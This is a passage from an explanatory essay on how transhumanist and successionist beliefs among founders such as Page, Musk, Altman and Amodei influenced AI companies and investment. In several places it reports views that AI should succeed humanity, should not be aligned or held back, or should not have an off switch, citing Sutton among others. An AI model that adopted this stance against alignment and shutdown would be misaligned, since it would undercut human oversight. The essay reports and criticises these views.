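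The partnership took five drugs into human trials, all for diseases of the nervous system or cancer, according to Calico's summary. The most prominent was fosigotifator. Cells under stress make less protein, which protects them for a while but can cause damage if it goes on too long. Fosigotifator acts on a protein called eIF2B to restore production, and researchers think the same stress response plays a part in ageing. In early 2025 the drug failed in a trial on amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement. pharmaphorum's *AbbVie exits alliance with Alphabet biotech Calico* reports that it also did not help patients' breathing or quality of life. News broke that November that AbbVie was ending the partnership, with the loss of about 100 jobs. AbbVie's stated reason was a move away from small-molecule drugs.

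Calico is still operating, with Levinson in charge, and announced a drug-discovery partnership with Nexo Therapeutics in May 2026. A month later the US drug regulator gave fosigotifator "breakthrough" status for vanishing white matter disease, a very rare inherited brain disorder that often begins in early childhood. The status means that early results suggest a substantial improvement on existing treatment, and it usually speeds up development. It is not an approval, and a drug for this disorder would not show that anyone can slow normal ageing.

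Calico has also paid for basic research that a drug company might not have. In 2018 its scientists reported that naked mole-rats, unlike almost all other mammals, do not become more likely to die as they get older. Interest in life extension probably made the most difference to this kind of research. AbbVie develops drugs for cancer and brain disease anyway, and might well have spent much of its $1.75 billion on them without Calico. But a search company had no commercial reason to found a laboratory for the biology of ageing, so Calico probably would not exist if people like Maris and Page had not thought ageing was a solvable problem.

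### Page, Musk and the founding of OpenAI

Page's views may have affected AI more through an argument with his friend Elon Musk than through anything Page funded. Musk says that Page called him a speciesist, someone who unfairly favours his own species, because Musk put people before future digital life.

Elon Musk testified about Larry Page on 28 April 2026, in his lawsuit accusing OpenAI of betraying its founding purpose as a nonprofit. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports his testimony that the two met in 2015 and that Page predicted AI would bring utopia. Musk said Page called him a "specieist" when he worried about the risks, and told the court that this was "the reason OpenAI exists."

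This is Musk's version of the conversation, and he was seeking more than $150 billion in damages and wanted the jury to see OpenAI as his attempt to protect humanity. OpenAI's lawyer said Musk had simply lost a power struggle and was suffering from "sour grapes". Page does not appear to have given a public account of the conversation.

The physicist Max Tegmark also described an argument between Page and Musk, which he heard at a party in California's Napa Valley, in his book *Life 3.0* (2017). According to Tegmark, Page defended digital life as the natural next step in cosmic evolution and accused Musk of being "specieist" for treating minds as inferior because they were made of silicon. Tegmark was not neutral, since Musk had given $10 million to his Future of Life Institute. But he was writing seven years before Musk sued, and he presented Page's position as a serious one. Page probably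 used the word "specieist", or something very close to it.

If Tegmark reported him correctly, Page had gone further than most transhumanists. Kurzweil argues that AI is a way for people to expand who they are, so in his view machines become part of humanity rather than replacing it. Page seems to have been closer to successionism, the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity, although someone can believe that digital life should be free without wanting people to disappear. Hans Moravec had told the Extropians something similar in the 1990s, but unlike Page, he did not control one of the richest companies in the world. Page's opinions still matter at Google. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Hassabis has said Page is again involved in AI there "in more strategic ways".

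Musk's claim that OpenAI exists because of the insult is much weaker than his claim that Page said it, partly because the date of the argument is uncertain. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk places it at Musk's birthday party in 2013, but Musk told the court it was in 2015. The two men may have had the argument more than once.

Neither date gives Musk's account much support. If Page made the remark in 2013, Musk waited more than two years before helping to start OpenAI. If Page made it at a birthday party in the summer of 2015, the idea for the laboratory probably came first. On 25 May that year, a month before Musk's birthday, Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Musk to say that if AI was coming anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He then suggested that Y Combinator start an AI project. The email, which became public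 through the lawsuit, gives Google's lead as the reason and does not mention Page's philosophy.

Musk had also been publicly warning about AI since 2014, and he announced his gift to Tegmark's institute in January 2015. His concern about AI was enough to make him start funding work on its dangers, even without Page's insult.

Still, the two motives are hard to separate. Page's opinion mattered to Musk because Google owned DeepMind and employed many of the best researchers, and Musk thought Page did not mind whether people stayed in control. The quarrel could well have made Musk more willing to say yes to Altman. He gave OpenAI at least $38 million, and his name helped it recruit. The trial did not settle how much the quarrel mattered, because the jury found that Musk had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Judging by the dates,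 I think Altman would have tried to start a rival to Google anyway, but without Musk it would have begun with less money and had more trouble hiring people away from Google.

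## What today's AI founders say, and the dispute over how much it matters

OpenAI's two best-known founders have said that people should merge with machines. Sam Altman's aims are easier to establish because he described them when OpenAI was still a nonprofit with little to sell, and he later invested a lot of his own money in pursuing them. He wrote in *The Merge*, a December 2017 blog post, that he expected AI to surpass people unless they destroyed themselves first. He thought that two species competing for dominance would come into conflict, so a merger was "probably our best-case scenario". Otherwise, people might serve as a "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade away. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system.

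Altman defined merging very loosely. It could mean electrodes in the brain or just becoming close friends with a chatbot, and he thought it had already begun because phones tell people what to do. Few transhumanists would call someone posthuman for being addicted to a phone. In a reply that December, Hudson (2017) noticed another gap in Altman's idea, the assumption that the machines would want to bring people with them.

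Altman's involvement with Nectome, a start-up that hoped to preserve brains for later uploading, is better evidence than the post. In March 2018, MIT Technology Review reported that he had paid a refundable $10,000 deposit to join the company's waiting list. He told the magazine that he assumed his own brain would be uploaded.

Altman's largest known investment in longevity is Retro Biosciences, which wants to add ten years to healthy human life. Fortune (2023) reported that he provided all of the company's first $180 million, about 50 times what Thiel pledged to Aubrey de Grey's charity in 2006. According to Contrary Research, the founder, Joe Betts-LaCroix, was already planning a company to rejuvenate cells. Altman wanted to fund a different idea, diluting blood plasma, and suggested a single company to pursue both. Betts-LaCroix would probably have started a company without him, but few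 investors would have provided the full $180 million.

In January 2025 Retro was seeking another $1 billion, partly from Altman, according to Fortune (2025). In May 2026 Retro Biosciences (2026) announced the "initial close" of its next round, at a valuation of $1.8 billion before the new money, but did not say how much it had raised. Its first drug, which is meant to restart the process cells use to recycle their waste, is in an early human trial. Trials at that stage mainly test safety, so nobody knows yet whether Retro can add even one year to human life.

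Altman also co-founded Merge Labs, which is developing ways to connect brains to computers. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) gives the company's long-term mission as "bridging biological and artificial intelligence" and notes that Altman is a founder in a personal capacity. OpenAI did not disclose the size of the deal, but SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026) cites figures for the whole round of $252 million from Bloomberg and $250 million from TechCrunch. TechInformed gives a reported valuation of about $850 million.

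Altman's tone has become much calmer. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) wrote that the singularity "happens bit by bit, and the merge happens slowly." He expected some people to "plug in" and many others to live much as before, having families, playing games and swimming in lakes. On 1 May 2026 he posted that OpenAI wanted to build tools "to augment and elevate people", not entities to replace them. This is compatible with his 2017 post, although The Nation (2026) described it as a contradiction. Altman treated replacement as the bad outcome in 2017 too, and augmenting people is a transhumanist aim. He holds that aim, and how he has used his money is stronger evidence of it than the words he chooses.

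### Musk and the bootloader

Musk used the bootloader image before Altman, who may have taken it from him. Arena's *The Silicon Man* quotes Musk's post of 3 August 2014: "Hope we're not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence." Musk added that this was increasingly probable, and he said much the same in April 2025.

Elon Musk's answer to the threat from AI was Neuralink, which he co-founded in 2016 to make brain implants. In a 2018 television interview, reported in Axios' *Elon Musk*, he argued that people must merge with machines to overcome that threat. Neuralink first put an implant in a person in January 2024, and the paralysed patient used it to move a cursor. The implant is a valuable medical device, but it is very far from enabling people to keep up with a superintelligence.

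Musk has also predicted that human consciousness could live inside robots within 20 years (Alleyne, *Elon Musk Says Human Consciousness Could Live Inside Robots Within 20 Years*). But in 2022 he told Business Insider that longer lives would suffocate society, because most people never change their minds and new ideas can't take hold until those people die.

On 5 October 2026 Musk seemed to stop regretting the idea that humans are a bootloader for superintelligence. He wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reproduces the post and the alarmed reactions to it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus concluded that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines. Dean Ball also took Musk to mean a successor species, though Ball works for OpenAI, a rival of Musk's.

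The sentence describes what would count as success for a bootloader, which doesn't quite mean that people should disappear. They could send AI to other stars and carry on living here. Eight weeks later, in an interview with Tablet magazine, Musk repeated that humanity might be a bootloader but said he was on humanity's side. In Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese version of the interview, he hopes that a superintelligence would look after people. So Musk wants to enhance people but has not settled what he would accept if that fails.

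### Amodei's distance and Andreessen's borrowing

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, deliberately avoids the language of transhumanism. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he complained that people who discuss radical AI futures often adopt a "sci-fi" tone, with talk of uploaded minds and space travel, which makes others take them less seriously.

In the essay, Amodei predicted that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years, and that this might double the human lifespan to about 150. After that, medicine might improve fast enough for most people now alive to live as long as they wanted, though he did not promise that biology would allow it. He thought uploading was almost certainly possible in principle but too difficult for the period he was describing.

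He defended the figure of 150 by pointing out that life expectancy had nearly doubled in the twentieth century. The argument is weak because much of that gain came from saving children from infections. The oldest people did not start living twice as long, and reaching 150 would require medicine to slow or repair ageing itself.

In a second long essay, *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei was warier. He still hoped for longer lives and greater intelligence, but worried that efforts to make people smarter might also make them unstable or hungry for power. He also found some risks of uploaded minds disquieting.

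Amodei therefore shares some transhumanist aims but keeps his distance from the movement. In November 2026 he had to answer a different charge, that he wanted people to hand control to AI. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) cited unnamed sources who said that many at Anthropic thought humanity should give some decision-making power to superintelligent systems. It also quoted an old company slide about a "utopia ruled by god in a box" and a passage from the 2024 essay that raised the possibility of AI systems distributing wealth.

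Amodei called the suggestion absurd. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that he distinguishes letting an AI finish a task, such as designing a cancer drug, from letting it govern. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, replied that the inference from Amodei's writing was reasonable and that other leaders at Anthropic had been more explicit. But the passage on wealth offered one possible economy among several, and Mills also quotes Amodei as saying that people should stay in charge in many cases even if they decide worse. The evidence suggests that he wants to hand many tasks over to AI, but it doesn't show that he wants AI to govern.

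Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, does the reverse of Amodei by borrowing transhumanist language for a political argument that doesn't depend on it. His *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of October 2023 cites Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, names Kurzweil among its "patron saints" and calls AI a philosopher's stone. Andreessen looks forward to settling other planets, but his manifesto contains no plan to end ageing or upload minds, and he denies being a utopian. He mostly wants growth, free markets and fewer rules, and he insists that machines work for people.

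Thiel may have had people like Andreessen in mind when he doubted that those building AI were still transhumanists, but he was wrong about Altman.

### Who wants AI to replace people?

None of the four has said plainly that people should make way for AI, but some others have. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes successionists as people who regard AI as humanity's rightful heir. Because they think AIs could become morally better than us, they consider it wrong to hold AIs back, or even to align them with human values. Enhancement is meant to give existing people longer or richer lives, whereas a successionist could accept a future without them or their descendants.

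The most eminent defender is Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, for work on how machines learn from rewards. In a *Wall Street Journal* essay, excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he compared AIs to children and asked whether a parent would want a button to switch off a child who misbehaved. When the interviewer asked about AIs wiping out humanity, Sutton said there was nothing sacred about human DNA. His comparison to children is clearly weak in one respect, because parents do not normally expect their children to kill them. Daniel Faggella, an American entrepreneur, has held events about designing a "worthy successor". Larry Page was at least sympathetic, if Musk and Tegmark report him correctly.

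*Suicidal Compassion* (Hendrycks, 2026) traces the danger to utilitarianism, the theory that people should maximise total wellbeing. If blissful AIs could fill the universe, a utilitarian might risk human extinction to create them, even without being a transhumanist.

Émile Torres, a philosopher and fierce critic of transhumanism who belonged to the movement from 2009 to 2019, thinks the focus on successionists spares other transhumanists criticism they deserve. In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) argues that most of them also want posthumans to take over from our species, as long as the posthumans are transformed versions of us. This is true of some, including those who hope to leave biology behind. But one person's choice to get an implant doesn't end anyone else's life, and the word "extinction" makes it easy to forget how that differs from replacing humanity.

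Nobody seems to have properly surveyed how common these views are among AI leaders. The writer Jasmine Sun attended parties and conferences in Silicon Valley and interviewed AI researchers off the record. Qureshi, who interviewed her, reports that the researchers' motives were mixed. People can be franker off the record, but outsiders can't check what they said or tell whether they are typical.

*Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes an AI developer who expected a benevolent AI to rule everyone but sounded resigned to this rather than eager for it, calling it "not my preferred outcome". Teslo had moved to San Francisco three weeks earlier. Williams cites her estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports a handover, but this is one observer's estimate and concerns safety researchers more than founders.

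### The TESCREAL argument

The strongest case for the influence of such beliefs is *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), a paper in the journal *First Monday* by Torres and Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who once co-led Google's AI ethics team. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism and five other movements: singularitarianism (the belief that people should work towards the singularity), cosmism (a mystical programme of spreading minds through space), rationalism (a movement to reason better), effective altruism (a movement to do the most good per dollar) and longtermism (the view that the distant future matters enormously).

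Gebru and Torres argue that these movements share people and ideas and have their roots in twentieth-century eugenics, and that the movements' beliefs explain why companies are trying to build AGI. They see AGI as a bad engineering goal, because nobody can test a system that is supposed to do everything. They would rather engineers build systems with a defined purpose.

There is good evidence that the movements share people. Yudkowsky and Bostrom, both from the Extropians' circle, later helped shape rationalism and longtermism. There is also good evidence of financial ties to AI companies, including the early backing for DeepMind and OpenAI. Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round of $124 million in 2021. In 2022, Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency trader and effective altruist later convicted of fraud, put about $500 million of his company's money into Anthropic.

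Some of the link to eugenics is also real. Julian Huxley became president of the British Eugenics Society in 1959, two years after publishing "Transhumanism". In 1996 Bostrom wrote to the Extropians' email list that black people were less intelligent than white people, and used a racial slur. He apologised in 2023. The email shows that racist claims could circulate in the movement, but not that they influenced the decision to build AGI. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also helped invent the statistical methods that almost every scientist uses, so an idea's origin is a poor guide to why people use it now.

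Transhumanists reply that eugenicists forced their plans on others. American states sterilised more than 60,000 people in the twentieth century, many against their will. Transhumanists usually want adults to decide what happens to their own bodies, and More built his principles around the individual. This argument is a good defence of implants and anti-ageing drugs, though people could still face pressure to use them if their competitors did. It is a much weaker defence of building superintelligence, because people who object can't opt out of the effects.

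Adam Becker, a science journalist with a doctorate in astrophysics, puts more weight on self-interest in *More Everything Forever* (2025). He describes an "ideology of technological salvation" that reduces every problem to a technical one, promises endless growth and offers an escape from death. This lets believers see making money as a way of saving the world. Becker also argues that plans for Mars colonies and uploaded minds are scientifically unsound. That criticism matters less for the question of influence, since a false belief can still lead someone to start a company.

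### The replies

In *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL* (2023), James Hughes and the researcher Eli Sennesh responded to Gebru's and Torres's earlier talks and articles. They compare the argument to a conspiracy theory, saying it relies on links between people rather than evidence that they share a plan. They also defend a long left-wing tradition of wanting technology to free people from work, illness and early death. They argue that the left would be foolish to give up these ideas, which don't belong to a few libertarian billionaires.

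The acronym also groups together people who want opposite things. Yudkowsky's institute wants AI development to stop, while Andreessen's manifesto lists the idea of "existential risk" among its enemies. Many effective altruists spend their money on malaria nets. Critics can answer that the quarrel is about how to reach a posthuman future safely, and that is partly true of Yudkowsky and of Andreessen's more radical allies. But if the same beliefs lead one person to build AGI and another to demand a ban, the beliefs alone can't explain why companies are building it.

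Torres has since made this problem worse by defining TESCREAL as "just a name for the dominant, orthodox Silicon Valley worldview", in a post reproduced in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*. Under that definition, it is not very informative to say that TESCREAL drives Silicon Valley. The historical claim that the movement helped to launch the race to superintelligence, which Torres (2026) repeats in *The Media Is Failing Us*, is testable and much more plausible.

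People may also adopt these beliefs after they start working on AI. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* argues that the dangers of AI are painful to think about, so people are drawn to ideas that make replacement by AI seem heroic or inevitable. An engineer who joined a laboratory for the salary and the interesting problems might pick up such a view later. Sun and Teslo would then have heard the same conversations even if transhumanism had no effect.

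### From £2 million to $410 billion

Profit and rivalry explain later investment in AI better than belief does. DeepMind raised £2 million, or about $3.2 million, in its first round in 2010. In 2025, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon spent about $410 billion on capital projects (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). That equals DeepMind's whole first round roughly every four minutes.

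The comparison is rough because Amazon's share includes warehouses and some of the data centres run ordinary business software. But even a tenth of the total would be more than 12,000 times DeepMind's first funding round.

Thiel's interest in the singularity led him to back DeepMind even though it had no product. Boards that approve data centres have more conventional reasons to spend, because customers already pay for AI and a company that falls behind may lose its older businesses too. Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI, $1 billion in 2019, already fits this pattern. That June, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, emailed Satya Nadella and Bill Gates to say he was very worried about Google's lead in AI. The email, which was later released in an antitrust case against Google, is about computing capacity and competition, not belief in a posthuman future.

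The companies also don't need to agree about the future to keep spending. Mills reports that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, has rejected any "handover" of society to AI. Meta is still building data centres as fast as it can.

Small early investments can have large effects, though. After Google bought DeepMind, Altman and Musk founded OpenAI partly to compete with it, and Microsoft then funded OpenAI to compete with Google. A few believers may have started a race that ordinary businesses now have their own reasons to continue. Large technology companies would probably have spent heavily on AI anyway, but perhaps later and with less talk of building a general intelligence.

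Founders' beliefs may still affect choices that competition leaves open. Qureshi reports Sun's argument that so few people can build the most advanced AI that their personal preferences carry unusual weight. Merge Labs is one example. OpenAI has a commercial reason to want better ways of controlling computers, but competing with Google did not require it to back a brain-interface company that its chief executive had co-founded. The example is small, since Merge Labs' entire funding round was about 0.06% of what the four big companies spent on capital projects the year before.
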